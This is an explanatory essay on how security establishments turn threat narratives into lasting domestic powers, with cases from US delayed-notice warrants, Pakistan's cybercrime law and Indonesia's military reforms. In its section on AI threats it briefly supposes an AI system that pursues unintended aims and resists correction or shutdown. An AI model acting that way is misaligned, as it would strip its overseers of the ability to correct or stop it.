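# How AI threat narratives are used to expand domestic security powers

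## What it means for a security establishment to capture a threat narrative

A threat narrative is a public account of who or what is in danger, who or what is responsible, and what must be done about it. Governments have long used such accounts to explain why soldiers, intelligence officers or police need more authority. Officials in countries as different as Pakistan, Argentina and the United States now cite dangers that include disinformation (false information spread to deceive), deepfakes (realistic images, audio or video of people or events, made or altered with AI) and artificial intelligence itself. Some of these accounts are accurate, but even an accurate account can lead to new powers that police later use against people who had nothing to do with the danger.

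Here, "security establishment" means a state's armed forces, intelligence services, police and interior ministries, and the officials who direct them. A security establishment captures a threat narrative when it uses the narrative to gain a power and then either turns that power on people who do not pose the threat or keeps it after the threat has passed. This differs from "regulatory capture" in economics, in which an industry comes to steer the agency that is supposed to regulate it.

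Motive plays no part in the definition. An official may believe every word of the warning and still end up holding a captured power, and a cynical official may ask for a power that turns out to do exactly what it should. Leaving motive out makes capture something an outsider can check against statutes, court statistics and arrest records. (Political scientists study the earlier stage, at which an audience comes to accept extraordinary measures, under the name "securitization".)

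### A four-part test

A case counts as capture if all four of these hold:

1. Officials name a threat, specifically enough that one can tell who belongs to it and who does not.
2. They use the threat to justify a power that is new, or wider than the one they had.
3. A military, intelligence or police body holds the power.
4. That body uses the power against people who are not the threat, or keeps it after the threat has passed.

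The first three parts describe much security legislation, including many laws that few people regret. Suppose hackers black out a city, and parliament responds by letting the national cyber agency order power companies to repair known flaws in their software. This case has a threat, a new power and a security body that holds it. The response is proportionate if the orders go to power companies and concern the software that runs the grid. But if the agency is using the same law three years later to demand a newspaper's subscriber list, that is capture, even though the blackout was real.

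Whether a response is proportionate depends on how well the power fits the danger. The power should reach only people with a plausible connection to the threat and be no stronger than necessary. A court or legislature should be able to refuse it, and it should expire. A government can fail badly on these criteria without capturing the threat narrative. For example, imprisoning hackers for life without trial would be grossly disproportionate, but it would still target the people who pose the threat.

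The test has two weaknesses. Its fourth part requires time and records, and security bodies often keep their records secret, so a recent law may meet the first three parts and remain undecided for years. Also, some threats, such as terrorism and disinformation, never officially end, which makes "after the threat has passed" close to unusable for them. In those cases, the test depends almost entirely on whom the powers are used against.

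### A worked example: delayed-notice search warrants

The delayed-notice or "sneak and peek" warrant, an American power unrelated to AI, suits the test well, mostly because the US courts publish figures on it. Federal officers who search a home must normally announce themselves and leave a copy of the warrant and a list of what they took. With a delayed-notice warrant, they can enter while nobody is there, look around, photograph or copy what they find, and leave. The occupant learns of the search weeks later. If a judge also allows a secret seizure, the police often make the scene look like a burglary, according to *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (Witmer-Rich, 2014). Congress wrote these warrants into federal statute in Section 213 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed on October 26, 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks.

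In July 2003 the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for requests to delay notice of a search, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2003) protested in a letter to the Speaker. The Department wrote that Section 213 was vital to "detecting and incapacitating terrorists before they are able to strike". It warned that a terrorist who learned of a search might flee the country, destroy a computer, warn the rest of the cell, bring the attack forward or kill a witness. One of its hypothetical cases was a search of a hijacker's hotel room before September 11. The Department openly mentioned "other serious crimes" too, and described a drug case and a child-pornography case. Still, its argument relied mainly on terrorism, and the threat was real, since the September 11 attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people less than two years earlier.

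It is harder to say whether the power was new. The Department called Section 213 "hardly an innovation" because federal courts had approved delayed notice for years, and it said this was why the section had no expiry date. Congress had reserved expiry dates for authorities it regarded as new. The Department's claim has considerable support. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021), a short legal history, describes two appeals-court cases from before 2001 in which officers had secretly searched suspected methamphetamine sites. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a persistent critic of the Act, has also acknowledged that delayed-notice warrants are older than the law.

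But those earlier courts disagreed about how far the law required notice, and on what grounds. Witmer-Rich argues that Congress did more than write down existing practice, because it chose the less exacting of at least two competing standards. The section made a legally uncertain practice uniform across the country, with no end date. It seems to have widened an existing power rather than created a new one. The Department's defense of the section was somewhat inconsistent, since the same letter called it indispensable to a new kind of war and too old to need an expiry date.

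The power belongs to federal law enforcement, including the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Drug Enforcement Administration. A judge must find probable cause before approving each warrant, the same standard as for an ordinary search.

Officers have used this power mostly to investigate crimes other than terrorism. In the year to September 2023, federal courts received 16,987 requests for these warrants and denied 73, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*. Drug offenses accounted for 72 percent of the warrants. Terrorism was not among the three most common offenses, the only ones the courts' summary ranks, so its share was at most about 5 percent. Figures for other years suggest that the true share is much smaller. The office's report for 2016, *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, gives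 a full breakdown and lists 66 requests for terrorism, fewer than for theft, robbery or immigration offenses. In 2020, officers used the warrants in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations, according to the Congressional Research Service, while the office's *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020* recorded 19,478 requests in total.

| Year to September | Warrants requested | Drugs | Fraud | Weapons | Terrorism |
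|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 9,191 | 77% | 5% | 3% | 0.7% |
| 2020 | 19,478 | 71% | 8% | 5% | under about 1.3%* |
| 2023 | 16,987 | 72% | 6% | 5% | at most about 5% |

*If each terrorism investigation used one warrant.

Witmer-Rich's figures for 2006 to 2011 tell the same story: terrorism's share never rose above 1.4 percent.

The use of delayed-notice warrants has also grown. The Justice Department counted 47 uses in the first year and a half. The chief of staff to the Deputy Attorney General, Chuck Rosenberg, told a House subcommittee that the total was roughly 155 in a little over three years (*Statement of Chuck Rosenberg*, 2005). That was under 0.2 percent of all federal search warrants by the Department's estimate, and Rosenberg called delayed notice "the exception, not the rule". The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2021* recorded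 19,666 requests in the year to September 2021.

Witmer-Rich, who thinks the searches presumptively unconstitutional and so has reason to emphasize the rise, warns that the counts probably mix secret searches of buildings with GPS tracking, phone-location tracking and the collection of e-mail. Some of the growth may come from a change in how investigators carry out those other searches, and the totals don't show how many homes officers have secretly entered. The mixing could also distort the offense shares. If investigators use GPS trackers mostly in drug cases, terrorism's share of actual covert entries might be higher than the table suggests. Terrorism investigators can also get covert search orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, as the Justice Department noted in its letter. A share of around 1 percent therefore shows that fighting terrorism is a small part of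 what Section 213 is used for, but not that the section was useless against terrorists.

Defenders can reply that there is nothing wrong with this. Rosenberg told the subcommittee that investigators had regularly used such warrants in drug cases before 2001, that a judge decides every request, and that delay is available only where notice might endanger someone, lose a suspect or evidence, intimidate a witness or seriously harm an investigation. A secret search of a trafficker's storeroom may be reasonable if a judge has approved it, as many people will think, but that is an argument for a general police power, and the public had mostly heard an argument about terrorists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, made this complaint when one year's figures showed that 51 of more than 11,000 requests involved terrorism.

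By the four-part test, Section 213 of the Patriot Act is a fairly mild case of capture. The fourth part clearly holds and the second holds in part, but judges keep a check that many of the world's security powers lack. No one had to stretch the law, because the text Congress passed in 2001 already covered evidence of any federal crime. Anyone who compared the speeches with the clause on scope could see that the power was broader than the story used to justify it. Outsiders can measure that gap only because Congress ordered the courts to publish annual counts when it renewed the Act in 2005. Before that, they had to rely on the Justice Department's own surveys.

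### Who writes the story

The case for Section 213 came largely from officials. The Justice Department described the danger, proposed the remedy and defended it afterwards. Other threat narratives start outside government, when a researcher or journalist publishes a warning that officials later adopt. Officials sometimes repeat the warning but drop the remedy the author wanted. For example, a scholar who measures how fast false stories spread may want better teaching in schools, but a minister may cite the findings to argue for a law that jails people over their posts.

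It can be hard to tell whether a threat narrative began inside or outside the security establishment. Officials brief reporters and fund institutes, so a story that seems to come from outside may have begun with a conversation inside a ministry. Where the public record allows, it helps to check who told the story first and what they asked for.

Whether officials write their own threat narratives or borrow them from outsiders matters to anyone deciding how, or whether, to speak about a danger. If officials write their own, a researcher who stays quiet protects nobody and may leave the public without an independent account to compare with the official one. Outsiders have more influence when officials borrow their warnings. They can specify where the danger comes from, what would remedy it and which powers would not help, and they can object publicly when a government misuses their work. They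 also have a credibility that a ministry has trouble producing for itself, because they gain nothing from the new power.

Caution can also do harm if the danger is real, because people may not act on a warning with too many qualifications.

### Three AI threats that debate runs together

The phrase "AI threats" covers at least three dangers with different culprits and different remedies.

**AI-made disinformation** works by changing what people believe, for example through a faked recording of a candidate or a thousand invented commenters who make an opinion look popular. It gives governments a reason to seek powers over speech, such as orders to remove posts, prosecutions for false statements, and police monitoring of social media. These powers can reach anyone who posts online, and the officials who decide what is false will often be judging claims against themselves. Of the three dangers,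 this is probably the easiest for a security establishment to capture.

In the narrative of **AI as a weapon**, the enemy is human and often foreign. Criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network, a terrorist group looks for help with a pathogen, or a rival state's army gains an advantage from better software. Security establishments already have responses to such enemies, including secrecy, vetting, export controls and counterintelligence. Researchers with foreign ties are most exposed to these measures, as are critics of the domestic industry once officials start to treat AI leadership as a matter of national survival.

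**AI beyond human control** is the fear that a system will pursue aims its makers never intended and that nobody will be able to correct it or shut it down. This narrative has no enemy in the usual sense. The danger would come from whoever builds the system, which might be a company or the security establishment itself. Proposed remedies include safety testing, limits on the largest training runs and inspection of data centers. These would bind a small number of developers, but a public body would still need the authority to gather information for inspections.

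"Catastrophic AI risk" cuts across this division. It refers to the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, whether by accident or through misuse. The term covers the whole fear of losing control and the worst cases of AI as a weapon, but very little of what people mean by disinformation.

When speakers merge the three threats, they can use fear of one to justify a power suited to another. Evidence that an advanced system might resist shutdown has no bearing on whether police should search private group chats for doctored videos, but an official who talks only of "the dangers of AI" never has to explain how the two are connected. This vagueness also makes the test for capture fail at its first step, because no one can show that officials used a power on the wrong people if no one has said which danger it was for.

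## Theory: how a threat claim becomes a lasting power

Most explanations of how a threat claim turns into a power start from securitization theory, which political scientists in Copenhagen began to develop in the late 1980s. "Securitization" means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. The best-known version of the theory is in Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The theory explains how people come to accept a threat claim, but it explains much less about why outsiders have trouble checking the claim, why the power outlives the danger, or why people with opposite motives support the same law. Economists have better answers to the last two questions.

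### From claim to measure

Suppose an interior minister announces that foreign-made deepfakes are about to set off ethnic riots, and that the intelligence service must be able to read private group chats before the coming election. In securitization theory, the minister is the "securitizing actor", the speaker who presents an issue as a threat. The nation is the "referent object", what is said to be in danger. (When the referent object is humanity as a whole, theorists speak of macrosecuritization.) The election date makes the claim urgent, because parliament may act too late if it waits. Parliament is the audience, perhaps along with the public, and reading private messages without a warrant is the extraordinary measure.

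The minister has made only a "securitizing move" until the audience agrees. In the 1998 book, an issue is securitized "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka quote this line in their review of the field, *‘Securitization’ revisited*.

The claim has to concern survival because ordinary problems compete with one another. Parliaments argue over whether to spend money on riot police or hospitals, but if the state itself may fall, every other question can be put off. Wæver's *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995) compares saying "security" to making a promise or a bet, where saying the words performs the act. An official who says it claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary. Wæver argued that because the state and its elites have the final say on what counts as a security problem, they can use the label to take control of an issue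 for their own purposes, and he doubted that anyone could easily prevent this.

### The audience and the setting

The audience is the weakest part of the theory. In the 1998 book, a threat need only gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and nobody has settled how to measure resonance. One scholar proposed treating a change of policy as the sign that an audience has accepted the threat, but Balzacq and colleagues point out that policies change by degrees. The proposal also risks circular reasoning, because if a new law is the proof that the audience accepted the claim, acceptance can't also explain the law.

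Balzacq and colleagues call the body that can grant the power the "enabling audience". Its support can be enough even when the public is unconvinced. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, for example, the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion but won the vote in Parliament. For the minister with the deepfakes, the enabling audience might be a parliamentary majority that would vote for the bill anyway, in which case the speech on television matters rather little.

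Whether a threat claim succeeds also depends on the setting. Curley and Herington compared how Vietnam and Indonesia handled avian flu. Vietnam's centralized government got its message across with little resistance. In Indonesia, where local authorities had more independence, the central government's attempts to treat the disease as a security threat kept failing. American warnings about cyberattacks grew louder for years, yet few exceptional measures followed. The political scientist Myriam Dunn Cavelty regards this as a failed securitization and attributes it to private companies' role in protecting critical infrastructure.

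Some scholars go further and doubt that dramatic speeches are needed. They argue that police, border guards and intelligence officers do much to turn issues into security threats through their daily routines, as they share databases and come to treat migration, drugs and terrorism as parts of one problem. The resulting measures may be ordinary laws. Section 213 of the Patriot Act fits this description better than it fits the original theory, since Congress passed it as a normal statute and judges approve each warrant.

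If these critics are right, the same warning could lead to a new surveillance power in one country and nothing in another. Researchers would have some influence over the outcome by choosing their words carefully, but probably less than the courts and legislature.

### Why outsiders struggle to check the claim

If a member of parliament asks the minister for evidence about the deepfakes, the minister may reply that it is classified because publishing it would reveal which foreign networks the intelligence service has penetrated. That may be true, but the member must still either trust the minister or vote against the new powers without knowing whether the danger is real.

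Security officials gain authority from the belief that they know more than anyone else about what is at stake, an argument that Balzacq and colleagues trace to the sociologist Didier Bigo and the political scientist Jef Huysmans. Officials often do know more, but the belief protects their bad estimates as well as their good ones. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025), a study of American texts about AI, notes that a threat claim can justify secrecy, among other measures. Once an audience accepts the claim, officials may be able to withhold more of the evidence needed to reconsider it.

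These conditions favor threat inflation, describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports, which can happen without anyone lying. An official who plays down a threat may lose their career if an attack follows. If they exaggerate the threat and no attack comes, they can credit the new power with preventing it. Officials can also release the alarming parts of a file and withhold the doubts. President George W. Bush persuaded most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but American-led inspectors found no such stockpiles after the invasion.

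A government may give the public the same short statement whether its warning is accurate or inflated, so secrecy is not evidence that the claim is false. Outside the agency, often only a legislator or judge with access to the files can tell which it is.

### A base-rate example

Outsiders can check some things without seeing secret files. For example, if an agency proposes to find dangerous people by screening everyone who discusses a subject, outsiders can use simple arithmetic to estimate how many innocent people the screening will flag.

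Say that 1,000,000 people post about a subject and 10 of them plan violence. A screening tool catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. This sounds like an excellent tool. But 1 percent of 999,990 is about 10,000, so the results look like this:

| | Plan violence | Do not plan violence |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 990,000 |

About one flag in 1,100 is right, or 9 ÷ (9 + 10,000). This is because the base rate, the share of people who are plotters, is so low that even a small error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones.

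Catching more plotters would barely help, because even a tool that found all 10 would be right only about once in 1,000 flags. The tool would have to wrongly flag far fewer people. For half of all flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 9 people, or about one in 111,000 instead of one in 100.

Broad warning signs do far worse. Suppose one poster in five writes something furious, and all 10 plotters do. Police who watch for angry posts will have a list of about 200,000 people that includes every plotter, but only one person in 20,000 on it is planning anything. The same problem affects any bulletin that tells police to look out for common behavior, including those from US fusion centers, the offices where local, state and federal police and intelligence agencies share information.

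Defenders of screening can reasonably answer that a flag raises the odds that a poster is a plotter about ninetyfold, from a starting chance of one in 100,000. If investigators then applied a second test with the same error rates, about 8 plotters and 100 other people would remain, or roughly one plotter in 13. But this works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated, and two tools that both react to anger will mostly flag the same innocent people. The consequences of a flag also matter. A quick look at someone's public posts does that person little harm, while a police visit or a permanent database entry is a serious thing to impose on 10,000 people by mistake.

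An agency that acted on every flag would therefore use its power almost entirely on people who are not a threat, even if each officer sincerely wanted to stop an attack. The officers might never notice, because when a flagged person does nothing violent, they can conclude either that the tool was wrong or that their attention deterred the person, and the second explanation is easier to accept.

### Why the power stays

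The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that legislatures only partly take back a power once the danger has passed. He called this the "ratchet effect", after the tool that turns one way and resists turning back. The two world wars and the Great Depression each left the US government permanently larger. According to Econlib, an online economics library, wartime powers survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. Its example is New York City's rent controls, which were left over from the Second World War.

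Many economists tested the ratchet effect against figures for government spending and rejected it when a crisis left no lasting rise. Higgs replied, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that crises also change the scope of government and the people who run it. He cited a biographer of Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war from 1940 to 1945, who wrote that war service gave a generation of educated Americans "a taste for power". They took their contacts and beliefs back to their law offices and classrooms, and some went on to direct American policy in the Cold War. Spending figures would not show this influence. An intelligence service that has hired analysts and bought software to read group chats will likewise contain people whose careers depend on reading them.

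Governments can also put a surviving power to new uses. President Harry Truman declared a state of emergency in 1950 over the war in Korea. The government later used it to justify sending troops to Vietnam, and it stayed in force until 1976, according to Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely*. France declared a 12-day emergency after the 2015 terrorist attacks and kept renewing it for two years. As it was about to expire, parliament turned emergency measures into ordinary law, according to Temple University's *Permanent Emergency*.

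Posner and Vermeule, two American law professors, are the best-known critics of the ratchet. In *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), they objected that nobody had identified a mechanism that lets executive power rise but stops it from falling. They thought the long growth of presidential power probably had more to do with technology and population than with emergencies. They also noted that individual rights had expanded over time, which a simple ratchet theory would not predict.

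It is fair to ask what mechanism would make a security power last, and there is a plausible one. Repeal takes a vote, and whoever proposes it risks blame for the next attack. The agency that holds the power will argue for keeping it, and the people it burdens may not know they were affected, particularly if the searches were secret. With an expiry date, the power lapses unless the government wins a new vote, although the French renewals show that legislators may keep renewing it.

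The ratchet is at most a tendency. As the United Nations expert on human rights and counterterrorism, Ní Aoláin found in *COVID-19, Counter-Terrorism and Emergency Law* that governments were using counterterrorism powers to manage the pandemic. She also found that some countries had dropped or substantially revised their emergency powers as the health crisis changed.

A harder objection is that a government may be right to keep a power. The September 11 attacks showed that terrorists could kill thousands of people at once, and Posner and Vermeule suggested in a later reply to a critic that public support for tighter security might reflect "a simple recalculation of costs". On this view, the question is whether the executive received more power than sensible legislators would have granted with the same information. This is a better question than whether the executive gained power, but outsiders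 can seldom answer it while the information is secret.

### Sincere and self-interested supporters

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government council that reviewed proposed regulations. Yandle expected businesses to fight costly rules, but found that some were afraid of losing them. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking on the Sabbath is wrong, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut down the competition. The two groups don't have to meet or like each other.

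Lee observes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win a ban by itself. The Baptists gave politicians a moral reason to vote for it. In the deepfake case, the "Baptist" might be a researcher who has documented faked videos and is honestly worried about riots. The "bootleggers" might be an intelligence service that has wanted access to group chats for years and a company that sells the software. The minister can quote the researcher and pass the law the service wants.

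Yandle also argued that regulators prefer simple rules that apply to everybody, because these are easier to enforce and require fewer judgments that could turn out wrong. This helps explain why such laws are broad. If security agencies have the same preference, they will favor a general power to read group chats over a narrow one that requires them to show a link to a particular faked video.

The comparison is imperfect because a bootlegger knows that the law is good for business, while an intelligence officer who gains a larger budget may believe in the threat as firmly as the researcher does. The agency also administers the law it supports, which bootleggers did not. Alcohol does harm people, and the bootleggers' support for a Sunday ban is not evidence for or against the Baptists' case.

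### Does the theory make every warning suspect?

Securitization theorists treat "security" as a status that a speaker and an audience confer on an issue, whether or not the danger is real. They can therefore study invented and real threats with the same tools, but they cannot use the theory to tell which is which. An engineer who reports a cracked dam and a minister who invents a plot both describe a danger, name something worth protecting and ask for quick action, so a reader who has learned to spot this pattern may start to distrust the engineer too.

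The simplest reply is that the theory explains how people come to accept emergency measures. Assessing the danger itself is a job for technical experts, and an explanation of why people accepted a measure doesn't settle whether the threat was real. Posner and Vermeule make a related point about panic, that fear is often the correct response to a threat.

A second reply is that the theory is useful even when the danger is real, because the choice of remedy remains open. Wæver asked whether environmental damage, a real danger, was best handled as a security issue, given that the word "security" brings to mind enemies, defense and the state. The political scientist Stefan Elbe found a dilemma in the response to HIV/AIDS. Treating the epidemic as a security threat could bring attention and money, but it could also move the response from civil society to military and intelligence bodies able to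 override the rights of people with the disease.

Some theorists distinguish the language of threat, which involves an enemy and an emergency, from the language of risk, in which a speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions such as safety margins. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells apply this distinction to AI and prefer the language of risk. Using it probably reduces the danger of capture, but the security professionals who share databases and draw up watchlists also say they are managing risk.

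These replies answer the charge that the theory debunks every warning, but scholars have still mostly studied securitizations that succeeded, as Balzacq and colleagues acknowledge. The research therefore can't show how often officials raise an alarm without result.

### What could prove the theory wrong

Case histories can establish the order of events. If the theory is right, officials will first name the threat, an enabling audience will then approve a power, and officials will later use that power on people the original threat claim did not cover. If an agency was reading group chats before anyone mentioned deepfakes, the threat narrative may have given the practice legal cover, but it did not create the power. Failed attempts are especially informative. If strong courts and divided legislatures block threat-based powers no more often than weak courts and united legislatures do, the setting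 matters less than the later theorists believe.

Counts of emergency powers across many countries are better suited to testing the ratchet theory. If the theory is right, the number of powers should jump in a crisis and fall only part of the way back. A steady rise that began years before the crisis would instead favor Posner and Vermeule's view that long-term trends explain the growth.

Researchers can test whether threat messages persuade people by showing a warning to a random half of a group, then asking everyone whether they support a proposed power. If the warning makes no difference, officials cannot be relying on it to win public support, although they might still persuade a parliament, as Blair did. If it does make a difference, researchers still have to show that public support leads to legislation.

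Testing the claim that broad powers fall mostly on the wrong people requires records of how many people an agency flagged, searched or arrested, and how many of them had any connection to the threat. The American courts' annual counts of delayed-notice warrants come close to this. If a screening program published similar figures and they showed that half its flags were right, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

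## Case histories: disinformation and the military in Pakistan and Indonesia

Pakistan passed a cybercrime law in 2016, and investigators have used it against journalists for years. Indonesia is still writing its laws. Its parliament gave the armed forces a role in cyber defense in March 2025 and is now debating whether soldiers should investigate cybercrime. Generals ruled Pakistan for more than thirty years in total, and General Suharto ruled Indonesia for about as long, until 1998.

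### Pakistan: the Peshawar attack and the 2016 law

On December 16, 2014, gunmen from the Pakistani Taliban entered an army-run school in Peshawar and killed nearly 150 people, most of them children. The government responded with a 20-point plan against terrorism, which included a promise to act against terrorists' use of the internet and social media. Parliament also gave military courts two years of authority to try civilian terrorism suspects, renewed it once, and let it lapse in 2019. The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA), which ministers presented partly as a way to carry out the plan, passed in August 2016 with no expiry date.

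The attack made the law urgent, but officials had wanted one for years. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's last military ruler, had issued a cybercrime ordinance in 2007 that later lapsed. Much of PECA deals with hacking, fraud and harassment, and a country with tens of millions of internet users needs some law on those subjects. The Act also created an offense of "cyber terrorism", punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and let the telecom regulator block content on grounds as broad as public order and the glory of Islam.

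Investigators soon used the Act against reporters. In April 2019 they charged Shahzeb Jillani, a prominent journalist, with cyber terrorism for criticizing government institutions, according to Human Rights Watch. A court in Karachi dismissed the case within weeks. In September 2020 three more journalists, Asad Toor, Bilal Farooqi and Absar Alam, faced sedition and PECA charges over posts that the authorities called "objectionable" and "derogatory". By early 2025, dozens of journalists had faced charges under the Act.

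Civilian politicians also used the law. In February 2022 Prime Minister Imran Khan's government issued an ordinance that raised the penalty for online defamation. The Islamabad High Court struck it down in April, and parliament removed Khan from office within days. His supporters then became the army's loudest critics online.

### "Digital terrorism"

In 2024 the army described these critics' activity as "digital terrorism." General Asim Munir, the chief of army staff, said in an Independence Day speech that it was spreading "anarchy and false information" against the armed forces and trying to divide citizens from the state. The army's spokesman, Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, complained that the country was doing too little about it and warned of legal action. Hussain and Ahmed (2024), in *'Digital terrorism' spurs debate on social media use in Pakistan*, noted that Munir did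 not distinguish between armed separatists and people who simply want the army out of politics. Munir also did not name any group or person behind the campaign.

In most threat narratives, the speaker warns of a danger to something else, such as the nation or its children. Here the army presented itself as a large part of what was under attack, so almost any criticism of it could count as evidence for the threat. A history student in Peshawar told Hussain and Ahmed that the term did not exist in Pakistani law and that the army had coined it to attack people who spoke up. Anis Qureshi, an expert on digital rights, took the army's complaint more seriously and said that abusive posts about the army chief had given the government a reason to restrict social media.

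Terrorist violence was meanwhile getting worse. On one Monday in late August 2024, militants attacked police stations, railways and highways in two provinces and killed more than 70 people, including 14 members of the security forces. The attacks support the government's claim that Pakistan faces a serious terrorist threat, but they are little evidence that the threat comes from insulting posts online. One journalist in Peshawar worried that time spent on the internet would take troops away from the fight on the ground.

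That July the government had also formally authorized the army-led spy agency, Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), to intercept calls and messages in the interest of national security.

### The 2025 amendment

PECA's next expansion, an amendment enacted on January 29, 2025, covers false information in general. Anyone who spreads "fake or false" information likely to cause "fear, panic, disorder or unrest" can go to prison for up to three years. Many countries have similar laws. The offense applies only if the person knew the information was false or had reason to believe so, which protects some honest mistakes. But as Human Rights Watch objected, the amendment does not define "fake or false", so police and judges have to decide what qualifies.

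The amendment also provided for four bodies. A regulatory authority can order platforms to remove content, including posts "against the ideology of Pakistan" and posts that cast aspersions on public officials. A council hears complaints, and a tribunal appointed by the government rules on disputes. The fourth body, the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA), took over PECA investigations from the federal police. Although the regulator's orders can silence a person as effectively as an arrest, only the NCCIA belongs to the security establishment in the sense used here.

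The Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, an independent group, predicted that the law would become another way to target dissidents and journalists by penalizing criticism of state institutions. The government had kept civil society groups and companies out of the consultation, so few people outside government could propose narrower wording.

### Wartime fakes and the order against 27 channels

The four days of fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 provided a better example of the danger than any Pakistan's government had offered in January. Fabricated material flooded social media in both countries. One deepfake showed Chaudhry, the army spokesman, admitting that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as true. In a larger war, a convincing video like this could cause panic or affect a military decision, and a government would be negligent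 not to have a plan for it.

Pakistani officials also spread fakes. The government's account on X posted video-game footage as if it showed the fighting, and Foreign Minister Ishaq Dar quoted a fabricated newspaper front page in the Senate to praise the air force. The new offense covers only falsehoods likely to cause fear or unrest, so it would hardly apply to a mistake like Dar's. It is more likely to apply to false reports of defeat than to false reports of victory.

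The Pakistani government's most visible response to the information war was to restore access to X, which it had blocked since February 2024. It did so on the day the fighting began, probably because officials wanted Pakistanis to join the argument.

The restrictions that followed had little to do with India. In an order reported in July 2025, a magistrate in Islamabad told YouTube to block 27 channels at the NCCIA's request, including those of Khan, his party and several independent journalists. The agency had complained of "provocative and derogatory" content about state institutions and officials, language close to that of the 2020 cases. Within days another judge suspended the order for two of the journalists, including Asad Toor. Pakistan's courts sometimes rule against the agency, but usually after it has already acted.

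### Prosecutions up to late 2026

The heaviest sentences came in January 2026, when an anti-terrorism court in Islamabad gave several journalists and commentators abroad life imprisonment in their absence. The court convicted them of inciting riots by Khan's supporters in May 2023 through material they had published online. Pakistani newspapers called it a "digital terrorism" case, though the court relied on anti-terrorism law, not PECA. Later that month, another Islamabad court imprisoned the human-rights lawyers Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha under PECA for their social media posts.

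Other cases from 2026 show how broad the NCCIA's work has become. *Journalist Razi Tahir gets bail in PECA case*, published by the website Journalism Pakistan, reports that the agency accused Tahir of posting false information on X. The site's *Rehan Tariq remanded in PECA case* describes six days of custody over a podcast that had allegedly hurt religious feelings and stirred up sectarian tension. That case concerns a real danger, since sectarian violence kills people in Pakistan. The danger is less clear in *Punjab bureaucrats file cybercrime complaint against columnist*, in which an association of civil servants asked the agency to act against a newspaper writer for the pun "Bureau corrupts".

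On November 18, 2026, the NCCIA arrested the journalist Shahid Maitla in Islamabad over a complaint reportedly filed in Quetta, hundreds of miles away. The authorities did not disclose the charges at the time, according to Journalism Pakistan's *NCCIA arrests journalist Shahid Maitla in Islamabad*, and a court later granted him bail. Without the charges, nobody outside the agency could judge whether the arrest was related to terrorism or false news.

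### Watching and filtering

PECA lets the state punish people for what they publish, and two technical systems also let it monitor what people say in private and control what they can read. Amnesty International described both systems in *Shadows of Control*, published in September 2025 after a year-long investigation.

The first is a phone-interception system. The telecom regulator requires mobile companies to connect their networks to it, which lets the armed forces and the ISI copy customers' calls, texts and browsing records. According to Amnesty, it can monitor at least 4 million phones at a time. The second is a national firewall, which inspects traffic on Pakistan's networks and can block or slow websites and the VPNs people use to get around blocks. It can cut about 2 million connections at once. In August 2024, officials had denied that a firewall was slowing the country's internet.

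The base-rate problem applies here too. United Nations monitors estimated in 2024 that the Pakistani Taliban had roughly 6,000 to 6,500 fighters. The interception system has capacity for more than 600 phones per fighter. This does not prove that the system is too large, because fighters have relatives, financiers and couriers, and there are other armed groups. But a system this large can easily be used on people with no link to terrorism, and Pakistan has little independent oversight to prevent that.

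The public learned of the phone system through a court case unrelated to militants. Khan's wife, Bushra Bibi, went to court after recordings of her private calls appeared online. The defense ministry and intelligence agencies told the court they had no means of tapping calls, but the regulator admitted it had ordered companies to install the system for "designated agencies". The case did not establish who recorded Bibi.

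### Indonesia: a cyber task for the armed forces

Under Suharto, Indonesia's armed forces (the TNI) had an official "dual function" in defense and politics. Reformers began to dismantle it after 1998, and a 2004 law barred the military from political and administrative affairs, as JURIST's *Indonesia expands military role in civilian affairs amid protests* (2025) recounts. Prabowo Subianto, a former general and Suharto's former son-in-law, became president in October 2024.

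Indonesia faced a real cyber threat. In June 2024, criminals used Brain Cipher ransomware to lock a national data center, disrupting services at more than 200 public bodies. The national cyber agency could not make other agencies follow its backup rules, and many had ignored them, according to the Lowy Institute's *Indonesia's cyber coordinator*. The military (TNI) had no formal mandate to help. Hackers also breached the TNI's Strategic Intelligence Agency. The military set up a dedicated cyber force in November 2024, according to EU SEE, a project that monitors conditions for civil society.

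In March 2025, Indonesia's parliament revised the 2004 law on the armed forces (TNI). The revision expanded the list of military tasks other than war from 14 to 16, adding helping to deal with cyber defense threats and protecting and rescuing Indonesian citizens (Isaac, 2025, *Revised TNI law sparks concerns over increased military control*). It also allowed serving officers to hold more civilian posts, including some in cybersecurity, according to DW.

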